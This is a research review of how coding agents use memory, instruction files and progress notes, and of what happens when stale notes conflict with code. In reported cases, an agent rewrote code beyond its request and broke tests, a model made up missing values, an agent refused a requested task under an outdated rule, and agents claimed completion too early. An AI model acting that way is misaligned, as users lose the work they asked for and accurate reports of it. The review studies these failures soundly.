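Much of what a session needs is somewhere in the repository, so an agent can often find the contents of a note by searching instead. *STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured how much a note can save in that situation. The paper proposes a memory store that sits next to the repository and combines the structure of the code, patterns from the commit history and findings that agents write down. The experiment used a simple prototype with text search.

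The researchers took eight real bugs from Flask and requests, two Python libraries. Each task described the symptom without naming any files, and the agent received the code from before the fix. In the first session, a Claude Sonnet agent investigated the bug and saved notes on its cause and on failed approaches. A fresh session with Claude Haiku then had to diagnose the same symptom, and succeeded if it named the file containing the root cause.

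| What the second session had | Successes | Median tool calls | Median input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 6 of 24 | 18 | 196,600 |
| Search and the notes on this bug | 21 of 24 | 9 | 43,300 |
| Search and the notes on all eight bugs | 8 of 8 | 8 | 41,700 |
| Whole repository in the prompt, no tools | 14 of 16 | – | 164,400 |

The notes raised the success rate from 25% to 87.5% and cut the median number of input tokens by a factor of 4.5. Sessions without notes typically used up their limit of 16 rounds of tool calls. The first investigation had used a median of 83,000 tokens. Together, the two sessions used about 126,000, still fewer than a session that only searched. But Sonnet is the larger model, so its tokens cost more.

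For the pooled condition, the researchers put all 26 notes into one store, so for any given bug, most notes concerned other bugs and some concerned the other library. Haiku still found the right ones. It also solved a bug that it had missed in two of three attempts when given only that bug's notes. However, there was only one run per bug, and a long project could collect far more than 26 notes.

Putting the whole repository in the prompt worked as often as using the notes, but one call used 3.8 times as many tokens as an entire session with notes, and every further call would use that many again. Both libraries fit in the prompt only because they are small. The web framework Django has 6.2 million tokens, 31 times the context window of the Haiku model in the experiment.

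These results come from an unusually favourable case. The second session had the same bug as the first, and Sonnet had correctly diagnosed all eight, so the notes contained the answer. This can happen in practice, for example when a session ends after finding a bug but before fixing it, though the next session usually has a different task. The experiment also did not test an ordinary summary of the first session. A paragraph in the progress notes might have worked as well as the prototype's separate notes on causes and failures. The search-only sessions could search for words but not for related meanings, and a better search might have reduced the advantage of the notes.

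Sehgal and colleagues suspect that records of failed attempts are the most valuable part of the store, and they plan to test this by removing them. They also warn that a wrong note could mislead every later session, a risk this experiment couldn't show.

Another of their measurements suggests what notes could add beyond a single bug. Across 852 bug-fix commits in four Python projects, they found 3,695 pairs of files that developers had changed in the same commit. In 23.5% of the pairs, one file directly imported the other. Following chains of imports connected 52.0%, and also matching test files to source files by name raised this only to 52.7%. These methods detected no link in the remaining 47.3%, where the files may, for instance, follow the same convention or contain matching logic.

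An agent that explores only by following imports would therefore miss many files that may need to change together. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers took the imports from the latest version of each project, while the commits were older. Notes can point an agent to these files, but it can also use the commit history to find files that often change together.

### When the next task is different

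*CoReMem* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested the more usual situation with ChainSWE, a benchmark of successive tasks in the same repository. Each task gets a fresh session that starts from the code the previous session left. The memory has to be ready before anyone knows what the next task will be.

The researchers gave the next session a complete record of the previous one, then removed one part at a time to find out what was worth keeping. The next session needed more steps when they removed the commands or the contents of the files that the earlier session read. Removing the agent's reasoning or the full text of its changes saved tokens without adding steps.

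They therefore built a short memory around two kinds of detail, which they call anchors. One is a location in the code, such as `rules/ast_if.py:34-58`. The other is a command that the next session can run to check its work, such as `python -m pytest tests/ -k sim102`. This memory was 6% as long as the complete record and saved as many steps at the median.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B. The token count includes the tokens used to write the memory. Mem0, MemOp and ReasoningBank are existing memory systems.

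| What the next session received | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 21.0% | 35.1 | 32,200 |
| Full history of earlier tasks | 22.4% | 32.6 | 39,000 |
| Facts (Mem0) | 21.5% | 35.9 | 68,700 |
| Guidebook to the repository (MemOp) | 23.4% | 33.5 | 50,400 |
| General strategies (ReasoningBank) | 25.2% | 34.3 | 67,500 |
| Locations and checks (CoReMem) | 23.4% | 31.8 | 32,400 |
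| The same, with a model trained to use them | 25.7% | 29.2 | 28,500 |

The locations and checks reduced the number of steps by about 9% and raised success by 2.4 percentage points, while using almost no additional tokens. The effect was far smaller than in the STRATUM experiment, as expected when the notes don't contain the answer. The number of steps fell for all six models, but the reduction was statistically significant for only three, where it was 9% to 13%.

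The last row combines the effects of the notes and the training. Li and colleagues put the trained model's benefit from memory itself at 2.3 percentage points, so roughly half of the 4.7-point gain comes from the training.

Judging notes by how many steps they save on the next task may undervalue some of them. A recorded reason for an old decision saves no steps until a session is about to reverse that decision, which may be many tasks later. The finding that the agent's reasoning was dispensable therefore doesn't mean that projects can stop recording reasons.

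### Keeping a record during long tasks

A note can also be wrong from the start, like the circuit-board summary in ReqMemBench. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *LongHorizon-Harness* by separating the work from the record of it. A manager that can't see the project keeps a list of requirements and chooses one subtask, which a fresh session carries out. An auditor, also starting fresh, inspects the result but can't change it. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the audit supports that.

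With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, this harness solved 80.7% of the 114 tasks in WeaveBench, which mix graphical programs with the command line. Claude Code with the same model solved 51.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench.

One WeaveBench task shows how a record can help. A dialog box in the network program Wireshark had stopped responding. The ordinary agent noticed this but went back to the dialog for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the record listed the failed attempt and what evidence was still missing, and later sessions concentrated on collecting it. But the harness also adds audits and fresh sessions, so we can't tell from the overall gains how much the record contributed.

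In *StateHarness*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare their system with this one. Their agent works in one session and keeps files on its current hypothesis, its findings and decisions, connections between files, and procedures that keep failing. The harness condenses these into a short brief for the agent. Before certain changes, it searches for other code, tests and documentation that the change might affect. If the agent seems stuck, a separate session looks through the records for something the agent has overlooked.

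All three systems in the table used Claude Sonnet 5 on 37 ChainSWE sequences. Tokens and time are averages, and the token counts leave out some of the extra sessions that the harnesses start.

| System | Bugs fixed | Working tests broken | Recorded tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 35.1% | 16 | 24,900 | 300 s |
| StateHarness | 39.5% | 23 | 35,300 | 383 s |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 32.5% | 47 | 208,000 | 2,214 s |

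StateHarness fixed more bugs than plain Claude Code but also broke seven more working tests. Leftover problems, such as outdated documentation and code that still used an old interface, fell from 60 to 43. On RefactorBench, a benchmark for reorganizing code, the agent updated related files correctly in 95.4% of checks, up from 87.0%. On five long command-line tasks, StateHarness averaged 0.576 out of 1, compared with 0.525 for LongHorizon-Harness and 0.427 for Claude Code.

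The records did not reliably lead to action. In one of the command-line tasks, the agent recorded that the data-compression program it had built missed its targets and might need more adjustment, then stopped without trying again. Zou and colleagues don't explain why StateHarness broke more tests overall. In one example it broke fewer than plain Claude Code, which left ten tests broken. With StateHarness, a further round of testing showed that a broad fix had broken another feature, so the agent narrowed the fix.

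Zou and colleagues gave the agent all the bugs in a sequence at once and let it work in one continuous session. StateHarness's gains on ChainSWE therefore come from keeping records during a session and don't show whether an agent starting a fresh session could use those records.

Small gains like these also need repeated runs to confirm them. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a harness that reminds a small Gemma 4 model of its last finding after earlier parts of the conversation have been cut. The model solved 47 of 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without it. Two runs of the same task without the reminder had different outcomes 19% of the time, so a gain of a few points on a few dozen tasks could easily be chance.

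### Adding and removing instruction files

Instruction files are the most common kind of explicit memory, and researchers can test their effect by removing them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) did this with four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written such files. For comparison, the researchers also had the agents generate files for these projects and for 300 tasks from well-known ones.

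Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. Generated files lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks and by 0.5 on the well-known projects. None of these differences was statistically significant. But generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With instruction files, the agents also ran more tests and read more of the code, but this extra work rarely turned a failure into a success.

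Lulla, Zhang and colleagues found a more favourable effect in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026). They had Codex redo 124 small changes from ten projects with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, median running time fell 29%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens fell 17%. The researchers inspected a sample of 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't run tests on the results, so some of the faster runs may have produced wrong code.

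Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to reconcile the two findings with 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex succeeded in 59% without and 57% with. The experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit and had about a 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect.

Khatri suggests that the earlier studies may disagree because they tested different agents, and a task that is borderline for one agent can be easy or impossible for another. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and it took more steps with the files. The studies also measured different things. In the experiment by Lulla and colleagues, the median total token count was 1% higher with the file, even though the agent finished sooner and wrote less.

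### Why specific findings can help more than descriptions

Many instruction files contain an overview of the repository, meant to help the agent find the right code. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first opened a file that the real fix had changed, and found that instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce that number. An agent can list folders and search for names in a few steps, so a description of the folders saves it little work.

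The same researchers then deleted the projects' other documentation. Without it, generated instruction files raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points on average and did better than the developers' files. These files now helped because the agent could no longer read the same information elsewhere.

Khatri examined failures in which the agent nearly passed. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it knew the rule it had to enforce but applied it incorrectly. A general guide to the project wouldn't have prevented either mistake.

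One fact in a file did change how an agent worked. The instructions for opshin, a compiler, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt, down from 3.7 without it, and its average working time fell from 45 to 34 minutes. These results come from only five tasks, but they fit the pattern, since the warning takes one sentence to read and a session could otherwise learn the fact only by waiting for the tests.

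A rough formula for the average number of tokens a note saves is

saving = q × s − r,

where q is the probability that a session needs the note, s is the number of tokens it would otherwise spend finding the information, and r is the number it spends reading the note. Suppose an overview takes 1,000 tokens to read and saves every session 300 tokens of searching. It loses 700 tokens each time. A 500-token note on the cause of a bug might save 20,000 tokens but be relevant to only one session in 20. If every session reads it, the average saving is 500 tokens. If a session opens it only when a search finds it, the saving is close to 1,000.

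STRATUM's notes did well because s was large and q was 1, as the bug was the same. q is much lower for most notes, which is a reason to keep detailed findings in a searchable store and reserve the instruction file for facts that nearly every session needs.

The formula covers resource use but not success, for which the evidence is less clear. In the CoReMem experiment, Qwen3.8-27B without special training solved more tasks when given general strategies than when given locations and checks, although it used twice as many tokens. General advice about how to work can therefore help even if a general description of the repository doesn't.

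### Memory in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code partly follows this division, since it loads CLAUDE.md and an index of the model's notes at the start of every session, but not the detailed notes.

Claude Code and Codex can also write an instruction file for a repository. In the versions that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, Codex's prompt for writing the file asked for an overview. Claude Code's prompt asked for only a high-level overview and warned against listing parts that are easy to find, but every file that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated still contained an overview.

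Optional notes can help the next session only if the model writes them. The small Gemma model in *One Run Is Not Enough* could save notes but did so in only 6 of 48 runs.

### Rules that remain after their reason is gone

When an agent makes a mistake, people often add a rule to the instruction file, and these rules accumulate. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tracked this for six weeks in a private repository that three AI tools edited daily. The repository held mostly text, such as job applications and language-study notes, along with some scripts. Its instruction file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. After Hassanzadeh Aliabadi limited the file's size, rules moved into other files that agents load when needed. The total rule text roughly tripled over the six weeks, even though a manual clean-up cut it by about a third during that time.

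Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5 to find out whether the old fixes were still necessary. The agent did each task three times from the repository as it was before the fix, and three times with only that fix added. The table shows how often each failure happened.

| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
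| Quoting a decision that a later one reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a banned punctuation mark in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running a command that deletes unsaved work | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

Three of the failures didn't occur even without their fixes, but of these, only the test for quoting a reversed decision removed a written rule. The ban on the punctuation mark stayed in the instructions in both conditions, and no run attempted the destructive command. The original failures happened with other models, and newer ones may no longer make some of these mistakes. The recreated prompts may also have lacked whatever triggered the failures.

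The "declined" results come from another rule in the same repository, which told agents to put off less important work when a deadline was near. The agent read the real date from the computer, while the old copy of the repository listed deadlines that now looked close, so in all six runs it refused the estimation task the user had asked for. The rule was reasonable when its owner wrote it.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model each rule was meant for and retesting it when the model changes. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

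Facts in notes go out of date too. Stale documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 failures in the repository's records, although a single day of checking found 35 of them. When Sonnet 5.5 audited the documentation, each run found only about half of 47 known outdated statements. An automatic check reliably caught the wrong counts, but someone has to write such a check for each kind of fact.

In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) propose a more general method, which stores a fingerprint of the exact code and data behind each claim a session records. An ordinary note might record that a session checked a price calculation, but not which values the calculation used. If one entry in a price table changes, their system withdraws only the claims that depended on that entry. In their test projects, flagging every claim connected to a changed file would have marked about 88 of 96 program behaviours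 as suspect, when only about 17 were affected.

Hsu and colleagues asked agents which earlier claims still held after an update. In all seven test projects, Haiku did better with the study's records than with ordinary notes or no notes. Sonnet made no mistakes with the records, but it often scored perfectly without them too, because it could work out the answer from the project itself.

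## Which source wins when notes and code disagree

Suppose a team's CLAUDE.md contains the line "Use print() for progress messages". The team later moves all its code to logging, a more flexible way of recording messages, but doesn't update the file. A new session starts with the old line in its context window but finds logging in every module it opens. It can't follow both, and its choice affects what later sessions will find in the code.

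### How often instruction files are out of date

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories to find one kind of outdated content: names of functions, files and other parts of the code that no longer exist. The checker flags a name as stale if it appears in the code from the day someone first committed the instruction file but not in the current code.

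The checker flagged at least one name in 82 repositories (23.0%), and usually only one in each. In total, it flagged 230 of 18,048 names (1.3%). When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names, 32 were outdated and the rest were false alarms or unclear. The checker also misses names that developers added after the first version of the file, and it can't recognize an outdated convention like the line about `print`. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate of how common the problem is.

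Large, active projects have the problem too. Xu and Wu found that an instruction to update a document stayed in the AGENTS.md file of Codex CLI's own repository for 24 days after someone deleted the document.

### When a written convention contradicts the code

To test which source agents follow, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involved four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or logging. For each choice, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file prescribed the other, while the request described only what the feature should do. Each convention appeared in the code in some projects and in the instruction file in others, so an agent's own preferences couldn't favour either source overall.

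Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) each did every project twice. They followed the instruction file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in 4.2%. The rest matched neither.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86% of its choices in those runs still followed CLAUDE.md. In one reply, it listed four existing modules and wrote that their conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the code as wrong. For choices about money and configuration, however, it followed CLAUDE.md less than half the time.

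Codex CLI mentioned the conflict between AGENTS.md and the code in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it went beyond the request and rewrote existing code to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The researchers then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, Codex had replaced a set of named values with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import them. Such a rewrite also removes the evidence that AGENTS.md was outdated, because the next session finds code that matches it.

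Agents are sometimes right to follow the file over the code. The two can disagree because the team forgot to update the file, or because it has just adopted a new rule and hasn't converted the old code yet. Zhu and colleagues put a new rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md and counted it as a success when agents followed the rule, even though all the existing code went against it. The agents in both experiments did much the same thing, and whether they were right depended only on what the team intended. In a real project, the commit history would often show whether the rule or the code was newer.

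Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found that agents followed a written standard even when the existing code used a better practice, which rules out good advice as the reason they follow it. They wrote ten rules in a file called STYLE.md, covering matters such as how to store amounts of money and record times, and had the existing code contradict either four or all ten of them. The file prescribed the better practice in some trials and the worse one in others. Across 39 trials, agents followed the file on every contested decision. When it prescribed the worse practice, they stored money as decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents.

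The next experiment measured how much harm an outdated standard does compared with having no standard. The existing code showed the better practice throughout. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks.

| Written standard | Decisions scored | Better practice chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| None | 1,065 | 33% |
| Prescribes the worse practice | 1,195 | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. This holds in their experiment because every contested line was wrong. Most real files are only partly outdated, so deleting them would also remove correct lines, which the first two rows of the table suggest can be very valuable.

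The 33% figure is surprisingly low, given how often agents copied the surrounding code in Zhu and colleagues' open-source trials. It covers ten quite different conventions, so agents may usually pick up some of them from code and rarely pick up others.

### A sentence that gives the code precedence

Xu and Wu repeated all their runs with one sentence added to the user-level instruction file, which applies to every project a user opens. In that sentence, they told the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

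With the sentence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code. All 160 runs passed the tests, compared with 89.4% of runs without it. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, which gives the team a list of lines to check.

The sentence doesn't distinguish outdated rules from new ones. If a team writes "use logging" in CLAUDE.md because its old code still uses `print`, the sentence would steer the agent towards `print`. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was the outdated source, so they didn't measure this effect. A team could state in the new rule that it takes precedence over existing code, as Zhu and colleagues did. The agent would then have two instructions about precedence, a combination neither study tested.

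### Paths and commands that no longer work

Code that follows an outdated convention often still works, so the agent may get no sign that anything is wrong. An outdated path is easier to detect, because the agent can check whether the folder exists. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real lines with outdated paths. Each was correct when written, became wrong when someone moved the code, and stayed in the file through 2 to 13 later edits.

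The lines contained a test command in pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code; the steps for adding a component in aghub, a Rust project; and the location of a file in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models. Claude Code had to fix 22 mostly small bugs, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across 732 runs, the researchers left the line as it was, corrected it or removed it, and changed nothing else. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

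| Line in the instruction file | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents followed a line mainly when the task led them to it. An agent normally runs the tests to check a fix, so the test command came up in nearly every pyflow run. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the fault, compared with 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. Agents ignored the outdated line in cog, but none of the tasks there required the file it mentioned, so this result doesn't show that they would ignore an outdated location for a file they needed.

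Sonnet used the old folder in 12 of the 20 aghub runs where the bug report named the function, even though those reports also gave the function's current module. A second instruction file in the repository also gave the correct location.

Agents that used an old path recovered in 130 of 133 runs, usually by searching. They typically reached the right folder or ran the right tests two tool calls after the first attempt. Agents given either the outdated or the corrected line fixed the bug in nearly every run. The clearest increase in tool calls was for Sonnet with the test command, from an average of 5.8 with the corrected line to 7.8 with the outdated one, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

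The outdated test command also caused a problem that doesn't show up in the success rate. It pointed to a missing folder, so it ran no tests and ended with an error. But agents had used a second command to shorten the output, and the shell reported that command's success instead of the error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check after the fix ran no tests. The agents later ran real tests, but an agent that stopped at the first apparent success would have delivered an untested fix.

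None of the 732 runs changed an instruction file. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 21 mentioned the mismatch in the final reply, and none recommended correcting the line. This didn't violate the agents' instructions, since their task was to fix a bug. But the next session loads the same line, so its agent may try the old path again. In Xu and Wu's runs, agents reported conflicts every time they were instructed to, which suggests that users can get such reports by asking for them.

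Correcting a line worked better than deleting it. Without the test command, Sonnet again averaged 7.8 tool calls, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, agents without the line guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of 80 runs.

### When a needed fact is missing

Guessing is common when a needed fact is missing altogether, according to the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues. In their account, an agent can get a fact from its context or from what the model learned in training. For an edit e, they count the facts that neither source supplies:

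D(e) = |C(e) \ (R ∪ K)|

C(e) is the set of facts the edit needs, R is the set in the agent's context, and K is the set the model learned in training. If an edit needs four facts, and two are in the agent's context and the model learned a third in training, D is 1. The researchers call this shortfall coherence debt.

The first test of the two sources used four invented programming libraries that no model could have learned about. Each task had 12 requirements. Without the rules or the source code, none of the 154 attempts met any requirements. With both in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine.

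Another experiment measured how missing facts affected test results. The researchers made eight groups of three files, with each group depending on a number stored in one place, and checked each group with four tests. When they removed the numbers for zero, two, four, six or eight groups, the median number of tests passed was 32, 24, 16, 8 or 0 respectively, so each missing number caused failures only in the group that depended on it.

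Agents often did that work anyway, using wrong values. When all eight numbers were missing, Claude Code with Opus reported in all eight trials that it couldn't proceed. With Fable it did so in six of eight, with Sonnet in two and with Haiku in one. Codex CLI with GPT-5 didn't report the problem in any of its eight trials, and neither did opencode with GLM-5.2 in any of its six. In three trials, Haiku created missing files and filled in its own values.

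On a long project, a guessed value becomes part of the code, and an agent that resumes the work later has little reason to doubt it. A note could prevent this by giving the correct value, or at least by recording that nobody knows it yet.

However, coherence debt doesn't cover disagreements between notes and code. If STYLE.md prescribes one convention and the code uses another, the agent has both in its context, so D is zero. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that something else must determine which convention the agent follows.

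### Does ranking instructions above tool output explain it?

Xu and Wu propose that models follow the instruction file over the code when the two disagree because the file arrives in a user message and the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give system prompts and user messages priority over tool output to prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or file to take control of an agent. Xu and Wu note that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. An outdated line in the instruction file would therefore have the priority of an instruction, while the current code would only count as information.

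Xu and Wu predicted from this explanation that agents would follow an outdated file even after noticing the conflict, and that adding an instruction to favour the code would reverse the result. Both predictions held, but they would also hold if agents simply preferred explicit rules to examples, regardless of how either reached them. The added instruction is itself an explicit rule, so its success fits both explanations.

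Comparing the three studies gives a rough way to do so. In each case below, the existing code used a different convention.

| What contradicted the code | Route to the model | How often agents followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | User message | 90% of choices |
| Rule in STYLE.md | Probably tool output | Every contested decision in 39 trials |
| Line of code in the task description | User message | 38 of 60 runs |

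The second row is hard to explain by ranking alone. STYLE.md was an ordinary project file that the tasks directed agents to reread, so its text probably reached the model in the same way as the code. Agents always followed the rules in the file, though neither source would have had an advantage if only the route to the model mattered. But the direction to reread the file may have given it some authority. Mohammadi and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the effect of authority from the effects of the text's form or the order in which agents read it.

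In Zhu and colleagues' experiment (the third row), the line of code was part of the user's request, but agents often followed the existing code instead, so a high-ranking route isn't enough either. Together, these results suggest that it matters a lot whether guidance is a rule, which specifies the option to use, or an example, which only shows what someone once did.

Zhu and colleagues' rule stated that it took precedence, but Xu and Wu's results also suggest that a rule can win without such a statement. Codex CLI followed AGENTS.md in 93.9% of its choices, although it doesn't add the "override" wording that Claude Code does.

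Some evidence suggests that the source matters when the form stays the same. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) placed contradictory written rules in different parts of an agent's prompt. Across 916 runs with nine older models, rules in the system prompt, project file and user request tied for the highest average priority. Rules in tool descriptions came next, followed by those in descriptions of skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. But a tool description explains what a tool does and isn't the output the tool returns, so this experiment doesn't test the distinction that Xu and Wu's explanation depends on. It also used only four pairs of conflicting rules, and only six of the nine models showed the same order as the average.

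Ranking may therefore contribute, but these experiments don't establish it as the main cause.

A rule's high rank also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In the main test by Huang, Que and colleagues, each task came with 25 to 35 rules, and the 12 models followed 72% to 86% of those that could be scored. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 5 complied with 78.0% of direct instructions but only 64.2% of conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, complied less than 1.5% of the time in one experiment, however the rules were worded. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), average compliance with instructions about the development process was 34%.

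The conflicts between files and code may have produced much higher rates because they involved short rules about choices the agent had to make anyway. By contrast, the agent can easily skip an extra step in the team's process and still finish a feature.

### Progress notes that an agent opens itself

The results for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md may not extend to progress notes, which agents usually receive as tool output. If agents follow an outdated instruction file because it ranks above tool output, an outdated progress note should have no such advantage over the code. If wording matters more, a note written as an instruction ("use `print`") could still override the code, while one written as a description ("progress messages use `print`") might not.

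No published experiment seems to have given a fresh session an outdated progress note and code that contradicts it. Zhu and colleagues point out that their trials cover only rules the harness loads, not rules an agent finds for itself. Other studies of memory have mostly tested facts that the code doesn't contain. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, for instance, nothing in the code showed which login module the team had approved. The tasks in *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) also depend on information found only in an earlier session's memory. Such tests show whether agents use a note when the answer isn't in the code, but not whether they would trust a note that the code contradicts.

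STYLE.md is the closest case, since agents probably read it as tool output and still followed it. Anthropic's harness also directs each session to read its progress notes, much as the tasks directed agents to STYLE.md. But unlike STYLE.md, which contained rules, progress notes mostly describe the state of the work. A session can also upload a file to check a note's claim that file upload works.

Agents generally seem to accept a correct record of finished work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) examined 114 cases in which an agent took over a task with a record that a particular update was already complete, and the agent repeated the update in only two. A false record, such as a feature wrongly marked as passing, could therefore mislead the next session. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites benchmark studies in which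 agents' claims of completion often didn't match the result.

Research on agent memory outside coding suggests that newer information doesn't always displace an old note. *STALE* (2026) examined LightMem, a system that stores facts for an agent and retrieves them later. When new information arrived, LightMem found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. The old and new versions then both stayed in memory. In a coding project, the agent can also check its notes by reading or running the code.

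Researchers could test this directly on Xu and Wu's 40 projects by moving the outdated lines from the instruction file to a progress file and telling each session to read it. One set of runs would keep the lines as commands, and another would reword them as descriptions of what the code supposedly does. Comparing runs with the commands in each file would show how much it matters how the lines reach the model, and comparing runs with the two versions of the progress file would show how much the wording matters.

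## Starting fresh compared with continuing the same conversation

In a few experiments, researchers have given two sessions the same files and let only one of them keep the earlier conversation. The session without the conversation often makes faster progress, at least once the earlier session has slowed down. This happens even though the continuing session should have more information. Its conversation, the C in P(a | W, p, F, C), can show which approaches failed and what the agent was about to do next.

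### Wrapping up early near the context limit

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to wrap up work early as it nears its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Anthropic found that compaction, which frees up space in the context window, wasn't enough to fix this. The model still continues from a shortened version of the same conversation, so the habit can persist.

Opus 4.5 did not stop early as Sonnet 4.5 had, and Anthropic came to regard the resets as "dead weight". The company published no figures for how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early or how much the resets helped.

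*Lost in Context* (2026) measured a similar effect on puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. When a model's written reasoning showed signs of worry about running out of context, its answers were less accurate, and they were shorter on puzzles that needed long answers. But harder puzzles could cause both the worry and the mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the worry did any harm.

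Agents also stop early for reasons unrelated to the context window. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) read 17 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol by hand for *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* In every run, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many of the hidden tests still failed. An instruction to continue can fix this, and the researchers gave such instructions in their longer experiments, which makes it easier to see the conversation's other effects.

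### The same code with and without the conversation

These experiments use ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the agent receives a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The agent can run the original, called the reference program, on any input and compare the output with that of its own program, but it never sees the tests that determine its score.

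Lyu and colleagues chose three hard tasks: delta, which displays the differences between files; lightningcss, which shrinks style sheets for web pages; and solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. On each task, a single agent in Codex CLI first worked in one long session. Whenever it stopped, it received an automatic message with the time left and a request to keep looking for differences from the reference program.

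After 8 to 12 hours, when the score was rising only slowly, the researchers continued from the same code in two ways. They either resumed the session and let Codex compact the conversation as usual, or started a fresh session and cleared the conversation again every three hours, with each new session continuing from the code on disk. They made six comparisons, using GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the lead was 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it was about half a point on lightningcss and solar, but 3.5 points on delta.

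That last case is also the only one where the fresh sessions ended with a clearly higher score. The code passed 81.8% of the hidden tests at the handover. Two separate chains of fresh sessions raised this to 91.7% and 89.3%, while the session that kept its conversation had reached 82.5% at the same total cost.

Lyu and colleagues describe the final scores in the other five comparisons as close. The table shows how far the fresh sessions got with GPT-5.6 Sol.

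| Task | Hidden tests | Passed at handover | First chain after 12 hours | Second chain after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 949 | 709 | 734 | 752 |
| lightningcss | 2,828 | 2,140 | 2,282 | 2,307 |
| solar | 1,978 | 1,314 | 1,407 | 1,424 |

These are gains of 2.6 to 5.9 percentage points. On delta, the original session gained only 0.4 points when left running for about eight more hours, so the chains may have had a lasting advantage there too. But two runs of the same setup can differ by 3 to 8 points, and each setup had only one to three runs, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference in the final scores. One of the solar chains lost 16 tests in its first session before recovering.

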